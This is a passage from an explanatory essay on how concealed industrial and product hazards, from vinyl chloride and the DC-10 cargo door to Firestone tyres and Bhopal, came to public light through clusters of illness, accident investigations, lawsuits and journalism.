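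If the companies had handed over the 250 ppm result in November 1972, and regulators had moved as fast as they later did, a new limit would have come about 14 months earlier. Some 6,500 Americans made vinyl chloride or PVC at the time, so the earlier limit would have spared them roughly 7,600 person-years of work under the old one. That is an upper estimate, since regulators might not have acted on evidence from rats alone. Even the earlier limit would have come too late for the four men at Louisville, who had all worked with PVC for well over a decade.

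### From 500 ppm to 1 ppm

Officials moved quickly once people had died. NIOSH inspected the Louisville plant two days after Goodrich's report. In mid-February Maltoni presented his results at a public hearing in Washington, so the deaths had led to the animal evidence becoming public within about four weeks. On 5 April, 73 days after the report, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace limit from 500 ppm to an emergency limit of 50 ppm. Four days later a laboratory working for the trade association found the same liver cancer in mice at 50 ppm. This time the association told the government. In October OSHA set a permanent limit of 1 ppm.

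The manufacturers sued and lost. The Second Circuit described their record as "a course of continued procrastination". According to the European Environment Agency, the industry had forecast costs of up to $90 billion, while a later analysis put them at $278 million. CDC reports that one manufacturer developed a closed process that almost eliminated workers' exposure, and licensed it to the others at a substantial profit. In 1976 Congress passed a law that requires American chemical companies to report evidence of substantial risks.

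### Why three cases were enough

CDC estimated in 1974 that about 25 Americans a year developed liver angiosarcoma. At that rate, the roughly 270 people employed in the Louisville section would be expected to have 0.0002 cases between September 1967 and December 1973. That figure is too low for a fair comparison because it leaves out former workers, and working men may have a higher rate than the whole population. But even a figure 50 times higher would be only 0.01 cases.

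The Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly *k* cases when chance alone produces λ cases on average:

P(*k*) = λ^*k* · e^(−λ) / *k*!

With λ = 0.01, the probability of three or more cases is about 1 in 6 million. By contrast, a plant that would normally have five lung cancers would have ten or more by chance about 3 percent of the time. The United States had 37 PVC plants in 1975, so it also matters how often chance would produce such a cluster in at least one of 37 similar plants.

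| | Liver angiosarcoma | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cases expected in one plant | 0.01 | 5 |
| Cases found | 3 | 10 |
| Probability of at least that many by chance in one plant | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 31 |
| Probability of this in at least one of 37 plants | 1 in 160,000 | 70% |
| Cases needed to bring that probability below 1% | 2 | 15 |

Ten lung cancers would therefore probably turn up somewhere even if the plants were harmless. An average plant would also have ten if its air doubled the risk, so the count alone could not show whether a plant was dangerous or the cases were due to chance. The lung cancers would stand out only if ten people beyond the normal five fell ill. Where 100 cases are normal, it would take about 37 extra.

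After the first deaths among vinyl chloride workers, the industry commissioned a study that found their overall death rate to be only 75 percent of that of American men. The comparison was misleading because people with jobs are healthier than the general population, which includes those too ill to work. The European Environment Agency puts the normal cancer death rate for such a workforce at 75 to 80 percent of the general one. The study also included many recent recruits, in whom cancer would not have had time to develop, and missed about three quarters of the workers with the longest exposure. Joseph Wagoner, a federal health scientist, counted only workers with more than 15 years' exposure and found 57 percent more cancer deaths than expected.

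Whether vinyl chloride causes brain cancer is still disputed. Sass and colleagues describe an industry-funded 1991 study that found 23 deaths from cancers of the brain and central nervous system among vinyl chloride workers, where about 13 were expected. Two years later, two of its four authors announced that the chemical was probably not to blame. Documents that the *Houston Chronicle* obtained describe months of effort by the industry to change the lead author's mind, though he denied being pressured. Three liver tumours had settled the question of liver cancer within weeks. Cancers of the brain and central nervous system are more common than that type of tumour, so the 23 deaths left room for decades of argument.

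### Clusters in towns

Most people who report a suspected cluster to the authorities are worried about their neighbourhood. Goodman, Naiman and colleagues (2012), in *Cancer clusters in the USA*, collected 428 investigations of such reports by state and federal agencies between 1990 and 2011, covering 567 cancers or groups of cancers that concerned residents. The agencies confirmed a raised rate for 72 of these, or 13 percent, linked three to a suspected exposure, and found a clear cause for only one.

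The strongest of the three links concerned a cluster of cancer in the lining of the lungs around Charleston, South Carolina, where 12 of the 19 patients had worked at the naval shipyard. Shipyard asbestos was already a well-known cause of this cancer. The other two links, for childhood cancers in Woburn, Massachusetts, and Toms River, New Jersey, were much weaker. In New Jersey, for example, the association held for girls but not for boys. None of the 428 investigations, therefore, clearly identified a new hazard. In an earlier series, between 1961 and 1982, CDC investigated 108 reported cancer clusters, hoping to find a virus behind them, and found no clear cause.

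Even the 13 percent is weaker evidence of real hazards than it seems. If an agency tests 567 harmless situations at the usual 5 percent threshold, it will "confirm" about 28 of them by chance. The real number would be higher, because residents call the health department after counting several cases on their street. In addition, about half of the concerns were about cancer in general, which combines dozens of diseases with different causes.

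Goodman and colleagues left out workplace clusters and investigations that began with known pollution, so their figures cannot show how often investigating a cluster like Louisville's reveals a cause. They suggest that the most informative clusters are those whose patients share an occupation or an unusual exposure. An employer also knows roughly what its workers handled, whereas nobody keeps a comparable record of what a town's residents were exposed to.

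### Workers who compared notes, and a doctor who was silenced

The pesticide DBCP made men infertile, a harm they had good reason not to discuss. The European Environment Agency dates the early warnings to between 1961 and 1975. In 1961 toxicologists working for its makers, Dow and Shell, reported in a scientific journal that it shrank the testicles of rats. In 1977 men at an Occidental Chemical plant in Lathrop, California, realised that few of them had recently fathered children. The first sperm tests found little or no sperm. Infertility is common enough that one childless couple is not evidence of a hazard, but very low sperm counts in one co-worker after another were as hard to attribute to chance as three cases of angiosarcoma. American officials restricted DBCP within months, although exports continued into the 1980s.

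The central evidence about DBCP had therefore been public for 16 years. DBCP was a concealed hazard only in the sense that nobody had told the men who made it. The case belongs under "before visible harm" if a journal article is enough to make a hazard public, but under "after visible harm" if the people at risk have to learn of it.

The cluster of mercury poisoning at Minamata came to light years before Chisso's evidence of its cause. Hajime Hosokawa, who ran the hospital at the company's factory, reported the first patients to the local health office in 1956. By July 1959, researchers at Kumamoto University suspected organic mercury. That year Hosokawa fed a cat food mixed with the factory's waste water, and in October it developed the same symptoms as the local people. Chisso's managers restricted his experiments and kept the result secret while the company continued to dispute the mercury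 theory. The poisoning went on for nine years after this experiment, which could have settled the dispute, and Hosokawa gave evidence about the cat to a court only in 1970.

Creech and Hosokawa were both company doctors who recognised a cluster, and in both cases what happened next depended on their employers. Goodrich kept quiet about the bone disease in 1964 but reported the liver cancers in 1974. By then, men had died of a tumour that was almost impossible to attribute to chance. The United States had also set up NIOSH, which had no counterpart in 1964 and had already demanded information on vinyl chloride.

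### How many people have to fall ill

Two or three cases of a rare illness can reveal a hazard if the victims belong to a group that someone can track. With a common illness, it may take dozens of extra cases, and even those may reveal nothing if the victims are scattered, as with the other insidious injuries.

These figures include only the people whose illnesses raised the alarm. By the time three angiosarcomas had alerted Creech, thousands of other people had been breathing vinyl chloride for years. ICI's international register of the disease recorded 103 cases among exposed workers between 1974 and 1983, according to the European Environment Agency. The men at Louisville had worked with PVC for 14 to 27 years before they fell ill. If the disease took roughly as long to develop in the others, nearly all of those 103 people had begun breathing the gas before Goodrich's announcement.

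## Crashes, fires and explosions: when an investigation opened the files

Accidents expose hidden evidence faster than diseases do, because nobody has to notice a cluster of cases first. When an airliner crashes, everyone knows at once that something went wrong. The wreckage often shows which part failed, so investigators soon know which company's records they need. They often have the power to compel people to hand those records over, as American air-accident investigators and the chair of a British public inquiry do.

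These investigations start only after an accident, though. Until then, a company can keep a memo about a faulty door secret as easily as one about asbestos dust.

### The door that opened over Windsor

The McDonnell Douglas DC-10, a large three-engined airliner, entered service in August 1971. Latches held its rear cargo door shut against the air pressure inside. Once the latches had closed fully, four lockpins were supposed to slide in behind them, and the outside handle was supposed to close only if the pins were in place. But a worker who pushed hard enough could bend the linkage and close the handle anyway, which made the door look locked.

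If the door came off in flight, the cargo hold lost its air pressure while the cabin above was still pressurised. The cabin floor had too few vents to let the air through, so it collapsed into the hold. The cables that controlled the tail and the rear engine ran through that floor.

On 12 June 1972, a ramp worker in Detroit used his knee to force shut the cargo door handle of an American Airlines DC-10, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor, Ontario, Canada* (1973). He showed a mechanic that a small vent in the door was crooked, but the mechanic approved the flight. About five minutes after take-off, the door blew off over Windsor and part of the floor collapsed. As Air & Space's *A Tale of Two DC-10s* recounts, Captain Bryce McCormick had used a simulator to practise steering the DC-10 with its engines,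 and he landed the plane back in Detroit. Eleven of the 67 people on board had minor injuries.

The police found the door in a field the same day. The NTSB concluded that the door's design allowed it to seem closed when the latches had not fully engaged. The agency recommended changing the lock so that nobody could force the handle, and protecting the floor against a sudden loss of pressure. Outsiders had identified both faults within months, before anyone had died.

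Two weeks before the Windsor flight, McDonnell Douglas had advised airlines to fit thicker wiring to the door because three of them had reported failing electric latches. In its bulletin, the company described the problem as flight delays. A cargo door had also blown off during ground tests in 1970, and according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, inspectors from the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), knew about it.

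### A private agreement and a private memo

The FAA's usual remedy for a fault this serious is an airworthiness directive, a public order that airlines must obey. It drafted one after Windsor but never released it. Instead, its head, John Shaffer, made what became known as a "gentleman's agreement" with McDonnell Douglas. The company would fix the door through its own service bulletins, which went only to DC-10 owners and were not binding. According to the encyclopedia article *DC-10 Case*, a public order would have helped Lockheed, which was selling a rival aircraft, and the FAA then had to promote the aviation industry as well as keep it safe.

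On 27 June, 15 days after the Windsor flight, Dan Applegate, director of product engineering at Convair, wrote a memo to his superior. Convair, a division of General Dynamics, was the subcontractor for the cargo doors. According to the summary in Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009), Applegate argued that the latches had become steadily less safe during the project and that the proposed repairs were "Bandaid fixes". He also pointed out that even a perfect door would not make the aircraft safe, because a bomb or a collision could make the floor collapse in the same way. He expected cargo doors to come open during the DC-10's decades of service, and thought this would "usually result in the loss of the aircraft".

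Convair's managers did not pass the warning on to McDonnell Douglas. The companies' contract had a "reliance clause", which required Convair to object to the design philosophy at the design stage or pay for any changes it requested later. DC-10s were already coming off the production line, so raising the matter could have cost Convair a great deal. Design News gives another reason, that the managers assumed McDonnell Douglas already knew. Both may be true, since the managers would have had less reason to risk the expense if they thought McDonnell Douglas knew about the problem.

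The NTSB adopted its report on Windsor on 28 February 1973, eight months after Applegate wrote the memo. The memo stayed inside Convair during those eight months, even though the NTSB was investigating the same door.

The service bulletins did not fix the problem reliably. One called for airlines to install an inch-wide window so that ground staff could check a lockpin, but the window was 15 feet above the ground and fogged easily. Another called for a metal support plate to stop anyone forcing the handle, but McDonnell Douglas did not mark this bulletin as urgent. Eight months later, several aircraft still lacked the modifications, according to congressional records cited in Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery*.

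### Paris, and how the memo came out

On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door about ten minutes after leaving Paris. This aircraft was full, with passengers above the weak part of the floor. The floor collapsed further than it had over Windsor and cut the control cables. All 346 people on board died. In McDonnell Douglas's records, three inspectors had signed off the support plate as fitted before delivery, but investigators found that it was missing.

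On 7 March, four days after the crash, the FAA issued the order it had held back in 1972. This telegram, the first version of FAA's *AD 74-08-04* (1975), required airlines to make repairs that McDonnell Douglas had recommended soon after Windsor. FAA staff who later wrote about the crash doubted that an earlier order would have saved the aircraft, because the aircraft's records wrongly showed that the work was complete. That is a fair point about this aircraft, but a public order in 1972 would also have told passengers and foreign regulators that the door was dangerous.

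Within weeks of the crash, congressional hearings revealed how McDonnell Douglas had talked the FAA out of issuing a directive. Applegate's memo became public about a year after the crash, through litigation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *In re Paris Air Crash of March 3, 1974* (1975), relatives and others filed 203 suits concerning 337 of the dead, and lawyers began questioning witnesses under oath in July 1974. On 12 March 1975 the New York Times reported that the engineer's warning had apparently never been sent on.

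The memo could easily have stayed hidden. In late May 1975 McDonnell Douglas, General Dynamics and Turkish Airlines agreed to share the damages so the court would not have to decide who was liable. By then the lawyers had finished questioning only 12 witnesses. If the companies had made the same deal a year earlier, nobody might have had a reason to look for the memo. Even when lawyers find such documents, the public may not see them. After a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky, the airline marked nearly all its documents confidential, and important evidence became public only through a federal court ruling, according to *The Erosion of Secrecy in Air Disaster Litigation* (2023).

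The DC-10 is therefore hard to classify. The faulty door became public knowledge in 1972, when it had caused only minor injuries. The memo came out three years later, after visible harm. Publishing it earlier would have added little about the door itself, because the NTSB had already found both faults. But it would have shown outsiders that a senior engineer on the project thought the repairs would not be enough and that aircraft would crash. The FAA would then have found its private agreement much harder to defend.

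### Challenger and Grenfell Tower

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to close the joint. NASA engineers had criticised the joint's design in the late 1970s. On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the rocket's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, warned a company vice-president that a failure could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". The night before the launch, he and his colleagues argued that the weather was too cold for the seals to work properly, but their managers overruled them.

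Within 12 days, the New York Times published the first documents, which were internal NASA warnings about the seals. The next day a Thiokol manager, Allan McDonald, told a closed session of the presidential commission investigating the accident that his company had at first advised against launching. He and Boisjoly testified in public on 25 February. The commission's hearings made the evidence public much faster than the DC-10 lawsuits had, partly because people who knew about the warnings were willing to talk.

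Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, burned on 14 June 2017, and 72 people died. Its outer panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The manufacturer, Arconic, had commissioned French fire tests of the panels in 2004. Panels folded into box shapes, as they later were at Grenfell, burned far worse than panels riveted flat. Arconic continued to sell the folded version, and a British certificate that builders relied on did not mention the bad result. In 2007 an Arconic manager asked colleagues what responsibility the company would bear if a fire in a building with such panels killed 60 or 70 people.

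The public inquiry heard this evidence in the winter of 2020–21. It also heard that Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, had added fire-resistant boards to a test wall in 2014 and left them out of its published description of the test. Some of this had become public in 2018, but the first phase of the inquiry covered the night of the fire, and it examined the manufacturers only afterwards. The inquiry could not compel witnesses abroad to testify, and several of Arconic's witnesses in France refused. In 2024 it concluded that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger. Arconic denies that it concealed anything or misled anyone.

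| Case | Internal warning | Accident | Warning to accident | Accident to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 | June 1972 (Applegate's memo) | March 1974 | 20 months | About 1 year |
| *Challenger* | July 1985 (Boisjoly's memo) | January 1986 | 6 months | 12 days (NASA papers), 4 weeks (engineers' testimony) |
| Grenfell Tower | 2004 (fire test) | June 2017 | About 12½ years | About 3½ years |

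Even the slowest of these disclosures was much faster than that of the asbestos executives' letters. But an investigation can shorten only the time from accident to disclosure, shown in the last column. The time from warning to accident depended on when the door, the seal or the panels failed, and in all three cases the internal warning became public only after people had died.

### Whether a near miss is enough

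If near misses made companies' files public, hazards could come to light before anyone was hurt. The near miss on the Windsor flight did not have that effect, and experiments suggest one reason why.

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one who failed, even though only luck had saved the near-miss mission from failure. In further experiments, people who read about earlier near misses felt the danger was lower and made riskier choices than people who had not.

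The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios such as a hurricane approaching a house and a storm threatening an oil rig. People took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened, but more precautions if they saw it as one that had almost happened. McDonnell Douglas called the Windsor flight an isolated incident, whereas Applegate took it as a sign that aircraft would be lost. The experiments tested individuals' choices in imagined situations, so they help explain complacency but cannot show how often companies hide what they learn from a near miss.

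Feeling a little safer after a near miss is not entirely irrational. Suppose that before Windsor an engineer thought a cargo door would open on one flight in 10 million, and gave the aircraft a 50 percent chance of surviving. The safe landing might reasonably lower the chance of losing the aircraft, once a door had opened, from one half to one third. But a door had now opened in the DC-10's first year of service, which might raise the estimate of how often doors open to one flight in 100,000. The overall risk would go from

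1/10,000,000 × 1/2 = 1 in 20 million flights

to

1/100,000 × 1/3 = 1 in 300,000 flights.

The engineer should now think the aircraft is about 67 times as dangerous as before, but someone who notices only the safe landing will think it has become safer.

Other near misses had as little effect as Windsor. A cargo door came open on a Pan Am Boeing 747 in 1987. Two years later a cargo door tore off a United Airlines 747, killing nine passengers. The NTSB partly blamed Boeing and the FAA for responding too slowly to the first incident. Hot gas had damaged the shuttle's O-rings on several flights before *Challenger* was destroyed. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission, compared NASA's confidence after those flights to that of someone who has survived the first shot in Russian roulette. In 2014 a fire spread quickly up a Melbourne tower clad in panels similar to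 Grenfell's, but nobody died and Arconic's test results stayed private.

A near miss did force disclosure at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only an inner lining about a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure cooling water. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American regulator, went through the plant's records and found that staff had seen and photographed heavy deposits of rust and acid on the lid two years earlier. In 2006 the operating company admitted that employees had knowingly misled the regulator about the lid's condition, and agreed to pay $28 million. Because nobody was hurt, this is a clear case of evidence coming out "before injury".

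Investigators had more reason to look through company files after Davis-Besse than after Windsor. Davis-Besse's operator had assured the regulator in writing that its inspections were adequate, and had used those assurances to postpone a shutdown. Once workers found the hole, the regulator had specific statements to check against the company's files. After Windsor, investigators had the door and a convincing explanation of how it had failed, so they had little reason to ask a subcontractor for its internal letters. The eleven people with minor injuries were also unlikely to bring the kind of lawsuit that later turned up Applegate's memo.

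## Lawsuits and journalism: why both usually needed victims

A lawsuit can force a company to disclose its files even when no regulator is investigating, but someone usually has to be hurt before it can begin. Reporters can publish a warning before anyone is hurt, but they learn much of what they know about dangerous products from lawsuits, so they also tend to report hazards only after people have been hurt.

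### How a lawsuit opens a file

An American lawsuit over a dangerous product typically brings out documents in five steps.

1. A product injures someone, and the victim or the family finds a lawyer.
2. The lawyer files a complaint, a public document that describes the injury and explains why the company is to blame.
3. In discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The lawyer asks for test results, memos and records of earlier complaints.
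4. A document becomes public if the lawyer uses it as an exhibit in open court, a judge unseals it, or someone leaks it.
5. A reporter finds the document, or hears about it from the lawyer, and publishes a story.

Anyone who sues in a federal court needs *standing*, which means an injury that has happened or is imminent. Most claims over dangerous products also require damages, meaning some harm that money can compensate. In 2002 a federal appeals court wrote "No injury, no tort" when it refused to let owners of Firestone tyres that had not failed sue as a nationwide group.

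People can sometimes sue before they are hurt. Some states let people who have been exposed to a poison claim the cost of medical check-ups before they fall ill, and judges can forbid a threatened harm. But these plaintiffs must describe the danger in a complaint, and they don't know enough to do that when the hazard is concealed.

The lawyer's fee is a further obstacle. Few injured people can pay by the hour, so the lawyer usually works for a share of the award, often about a third. Suppose a family has an even chance of winning $3 million over a fatal crash. The lawyer's expected fee is

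1/2 × 1/3 × $3,000,000 = $500,000,

which justifies spending $200,000 on engineers. The owner of four sound tyres worth $400 would bring in $133 at most.

A single case of a slow disease may not pay a lawyer either. By 1981 the average award against the asbestos company Johns-Manville was $16,000, of which a one-third fee would be about $5,300, while the company spent $23,400 defending each claim. A lawyer could make money only by using the same documents in many cases. Calhoun and Hiller cite an estimate that the asbestos industry and its insurers had spent $606 million on defence by August 1982, compared with $164 million for the plaintiffs.

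### Firestone's tyres

Ford fitted Firestone tyres to the Explorer, its sport utility vehicle, from 1990. The tread on some of them peeled off at high speed, and the vehicle could then roll over. CBS News' *Hush Money?* (2000) dates the first lawsuits and the first known death to 1992. That year customers returned more than 1,400 tyres from Firestone's factory in Wilson, North Carolina, because the layers had separated or seemed to be separating.

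The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, knew much less. Its administrator said that it had received about 46 complaints in ten years, while Firestone knew of about 2,000 claims it was not required to report. These figures come from a magazine article on the website of the Roberts Law Firm, which represents plaintiffs. The article also says that in June 1998 an employee of the insurer State Farm reported 21 accidents to NHTSA, and that the agency never investigated.

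In November 1999 Anna Werner, a reporter at the Houston television station KHOU, called a local lawyer to ask for news. The lawyer mentioned a fatal crash caused by tread separation and sent her to another lawyer (Shepard 2000, *Local Heroes*). By January she had found about two dozen cases, with nearly 30 deaths. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, told her that the real number of cases was probably 20 times as high.

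KHOU broadcast the story on 7 February 2000. Viewers rang to describe their own crashes, and the station publicised NHTSA's hotline at the agency's request. Complaints to NHTSA doubled between March and May. Firestone accused the station of falsehoods, and for months hardly any other news organisation followed up.

NHTSA opened a formal investigation on 2 May. On 31 July KHOU and Strategic Safety, a consultancy that worked on vehicle defects, revealed that Ford was replacing the tyres in Venezuela. Ford had begun doing the same in Saudi Arabia in September 1999, according to Poynter (2002), but American law did not require it to report foreign campaigns. (Congress tightened the reporting rules later in 2000.) On 9 August, 184 days after the first broadcast, the companies announced a recall of 14.4 million tyres, of which about 6.5 million were still in use.

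Firestone had evidence of a problem when the tyres were returned to it in 1992, if the test is what a competent employee would have understood. The company maintained that it learned of the defect only in the summer of 2000, when Ford asked for its claims data (The Auto Channel, 2000). Lawyers had linked the crashes to the tyres eight years earlier, so the case counts as "after visible harm", although for most of those years the harm was visible mainly to families and their lawyers.

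### Who could have told the regulator

In June 2001 the New York Times reported that lawyers and Strategic Safety had recognised a pattern of failures in 1996 but had not told NHTSA because they feared compromising their lawsuits. The newspaper put the number of deaths in the next four years at 190.

Strategic Safety disputed this in a statement on The Auto Channel, *Strategic Safety Clarifies the New York Times Article* (2001). The consultancy said it began looking in 1996 but had found only about 30 cases by 1998, all in public lawsuits or NHTSA's own complaints. It said it then alerted the national media. It also counted 36 complaints about tyre failures on two Ford models in NHTSA's database in June 1999, where Ford claimed to have found two.

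That reply casts more doubt on the 1996 date than on the main charge. Strategic Safety says it told reporters about the pattern in 1998, and the only talks with NHTSA it describes took place in the months before the May 2000 investigation.

The 190 deaths are at most an upper limit on what an earlier warning could have prevented. NHTSA did not act on State Farm's 21 accidents, so a handful of cases in 1996 might not have prompted it to act either. Other death counts don't resolve this, because they cover different things. A plaintiffs' lawyer found at least 35 deaths in lawsuits and claims from before May 2000, according to The Auto Channel's *Ford, Firestone Knew of 35 Deaths, 130 Injuries* (2000). Shepard gives 119 by 1 November 2000, and later totals passed 200. Much of that rise came from people reporting old crashes, so subtracting one total from another doesn't show how many people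 died in between.

Some people died after television had reported the pattern. Bill Touchton, a Florida minister, died on 3 July 2000 when a Firestone tyre came apart on a friend's Explorer, five months after KHOU's broadcast and five weeks before the recall.

### Secrecy orders and settlements

Firestone would not hand over internal documents until the plaintiff's lawyer signed a *protective order*, which lets a lawyer use documents in a case but forbids sharing them. Bruce Kaster, a Florida lawyer who had sued tyre makers for 15 years, told Shepard that he could not pass what he knew to other lawyers or to the press. The document showing the Wilson factory's returns became public only after CBS News and other organisations asked a judge to unseal it.

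That document came from a suit by Kim Van Etten, whose son Daniel died in a 1997 crash. A year and a half after suing, she settled and agreed to keep the amount secret. She was told that continuing could take six years, and she said the case "was killing me". She later felt partly responsible for the deaths that followed. Her decision was reasonable for a grieving parent, and her lawyer's duty was to her, but the secrecy harmed drivers who had no say in the agreement.

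Lorna Schofield, a corporate lawyer who led an American Bar Association task force on protective orders, defended them to CBS News. She argued that companies need protection from lawyers who pick out a "sexy document" for the media, and that the orders speed cases up. She also argued that civil suits exist to get money for an injury, not to publicise society's ills. That description of their purpose is hard to fault, and it is a good reason not to rely on civil suits for warnings.

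Secrecy explains only part of the Firestone case, since the complaints were public. Anyone could have collected them from courthouses around the country, and Werner built much of her story that way. The secrecy orders hid the company's own data, which would have shown that her two dozen cases were part of a much larger problem. In May and July 2000, two judges refused to let Firestone keep testimony private, and reporters could then get far more of it.

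Goodyear kept similar data secret for longer. In 2003 it stopped making a tyre used on motor homes. In 2018, when few of the tyres can still have been in use, an Arizona judge wrote in a ruling that information about the tyre's design and testing should be public because it revealed "a substantial potential risk to public health or safety" (quoted in Fortune's *Faulty Goodyear Tires May Have Caused Scores of Deaths and Injuries*, 2018).

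### Whether the threat of suits keeps files shut

The sociologists Calhoun and Hiller argue that the threat of lawsuits can make companies conceal hazards. A manager who expects claims will treat every health record as a legal risk, collect as little information as possible, and share less of it. Some companies may keep senior executives ignorant so that they can honestly deny knowing. In their study of Johns-Manville, Calhoun and Hiller found nothing in the litigation to suggest that hiding the problem and then fighting every suit would be a bad choice, in purely economic terms, for managers in the same position.

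A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a company would face $100 million in claims if it disclosed a danger today. If it keeps quiet, more people will be hurt and the claims will reach $300 million, but only if someone finds the file. Silence is cheaper on average whenever the chance of that is below

100 / 300 = one third.

If the chance is one in four, for instance, silence costs $75 million on average. The managers who decide may also have left before the company has to pay. None of the senior people behind Johns-Manville's original concealment lived to face the consequences.

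The asbestos papers offer some direct support. In 1955 the director of the Saranac Laboratories asked an industry body to fund research that would produce facts "to combat unjust compensation claims", so fear of claims was shaping what the industry chose to study. But the companies also wanted to keep selling asbestos, a motive they would have had without any lawsuits.

Without lawsuits, though, many files would probably have stayed secret. A plaintiff's lawyer found the asbestos executives' letters, and Calhoun and Hiller credit litigation with a "crucial role" in making Johns-Manville face any responsibility. The case of General Tire, a Firestone rival, is stronger evidence because a regulator had already asked for the company's documents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *General Tire Accused of Deceiving U.S. in Probe*, NHTSA requested documents about peeling treads in 1993, received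 data that left out apparently important evidence, and closed its investigation that July. Lawsuits later uncovered the missing evidence. Court papers linked at least 18 deaths to one of the models, and most of the casualties came after NHTSA had closed the case. The episode also makes the Firestone lawyers' distrust of NHTSA easier to understand, since a company can cite a closed investigation in its defence.

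Both arguments can be right, because they apply at different times. Before anyone is hurt, the prospect of claims gives a company a reason to keep quiet, and no injured person exists who could force it to disclose its files. After people are hurt, lawsuits become one of the few ways to obtain the evidence. Calhoun and Hiller propose compulsory insurance to compensate victims and continuous collection of health data, with lawsuits as a backup. That might reduce the incentive to hide a danger, though managers would still want to protect sales.

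### The Pinto memorandum

The Ford Pinto case is a famous example of Schofield's worry about the "sexy document". The Pinto, a small car launched in 1970, had its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it. Lawyers preparing cases against Ford gave information to the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a paper in *Business Ethics Quarterly*, includes the group's account that it passed the material to the journalist Mark Dowie.

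Dowie's article, Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), claimed that Ford had put off cheap improvements for eight years because a cost-benefit analysis showed they would not pay. The magazine also printed the calculation, in Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977). It valued a death at $200,000, a serious burn at $67,000 and a burned vehicle at $700:

- **Benefits:** 180 × $200,000 + 180 × $67,000 + 2,100 × $700 = $49.5 million
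- **Costs:** 12.5 million vehicles × $11 = about $137 million

Ford wrote the memorandum for federal regulators, who themselves put a money value on a life. According to WardsAuto's summary of *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, the memorandum concerned fires after rollovers in American vehicles generally, not rear-end crashes, and didn't estimate the cost of lawsuits. Many readers misread it as showing that Ford had decided it was cheaper to let Pinto drivers burn and pay their families.

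The printed version supports him. Its title refers to a rollover test, and it covers 12.5 million vehicles, about six times the number of Pintos that Dowie said were on the road.

Schwartz's correction does not prove the fuel tank was safe. In figures he cites, the Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year per million cars, slightly below the 7.3 for small cars generally. But in another comparison, its rate of fatal fires after rear-end collisions was about 22 percent higher than that of other small cars, although he warned that the groups were not fully comparable. In June 1978 Ford agreed to recall about 1.4 million cars and fit them with a shield and a longer filler pipe. Dowie's article therefore helped get a real weakness repaired, although it misdescribed its most famous piece of evidence.

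### What reporters work from

Mark Skertic of the Chicago Sun-Times was investigating tyres at the same time as Werner, and he too had started from a lawyer's remark about an unusual case. By January 2000 he had a database of about 100 accidents involving several tyre brands, in which 43 people had died. When he called NHTSA that month, the agency told him it had barely any complaints.

Werner's sources included lawyers, court papers, bereaved families, expert witnesses who regularly testified against tyre companies, and a former Firestone worker. Firestone complained that plaintiffs' lawyers and their experts had co-opted her. The complaint was self-serving, and the recall undermined it, but she did depend heavily on people suing the company.

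American law also generally protects a reporter who gives a fair account of a court filing, but a reporter who makes the same accusation from a private tip may have to prove it. KHOU's news director told Poynter that a lawsuit from companies of this size could cost the station millions of dollars. An editor will find it easier to take that risk with 30 deaths on record than with an engineer's prediction.

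Even deaths may not be enough to bring a hazard to public attention. Another Houston station, KPRC, reported three Explorer crashes in 1996, after a local television reporter died in one. The journalist who covered them left the next year, and the station dropped the subject. Before the year of the recall, so few reporters had contacted Kaster that he could name them all, but that year he spoke to 131 journalists.

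The closest well-known study of what prompts such stories, Gregory Miller's *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud* (2006), reported that the press had publicly identified fewer than a third of the frauds in its sample before the company or the regulator did. Some of those articles came from reporters' own analysis, while others repeated allegations by analysts, auditors or people who were suing. Reporters can analyse traces of fraud in published accounts without a victim's help. Faulty tyres and poisonous dust leave far fewer such traces, so safety reporters probably depend even more on lawsuits.

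### The articles about Bhopal

Rajkumar Keswani, a journalist in the Indian city of Bhopal, published warnings about a local pesticide plant before the disaster he feared happened. The plant, run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary, made pesticides from methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous liquid that evaporates easily, and stored the chemical in tanks near crowded neighbourhoods. Keswani began asking questions after a worker he knew died from a leak of phosgene, another poisonous chemical, in December 1981. In May 1982, a team of Union Carbide's American engineers inspected the plant and reported a risk of toxic releases to the company.

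In September and October 1982 Keswani published a series of articles in *Rapat*, his small Hindi weekly. One described Bhopal as sitting on the mouth of a volcano. He also wrote to the state's chief minister, and in June 1984 he repeated the warning in *Jansatta*, a much larger newspaper. The authorities took no effective action. On the night of 2 December 1984 methyl isocyanate escaped from a tank and killed thousands of people.

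Keswani's articles came out more than two years before the people living around the plant were hurt, though he began investigating because a worker had died. He had only that death and a prediction to report, in a paper that few people read, so his articles had little of what made KHOU's broadcast effective. Werner could show viewers a widow who had lost both legs, and the calls that followed gave NHTSA a reason to investigate.

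## When insiders spoke before anyone was hurt

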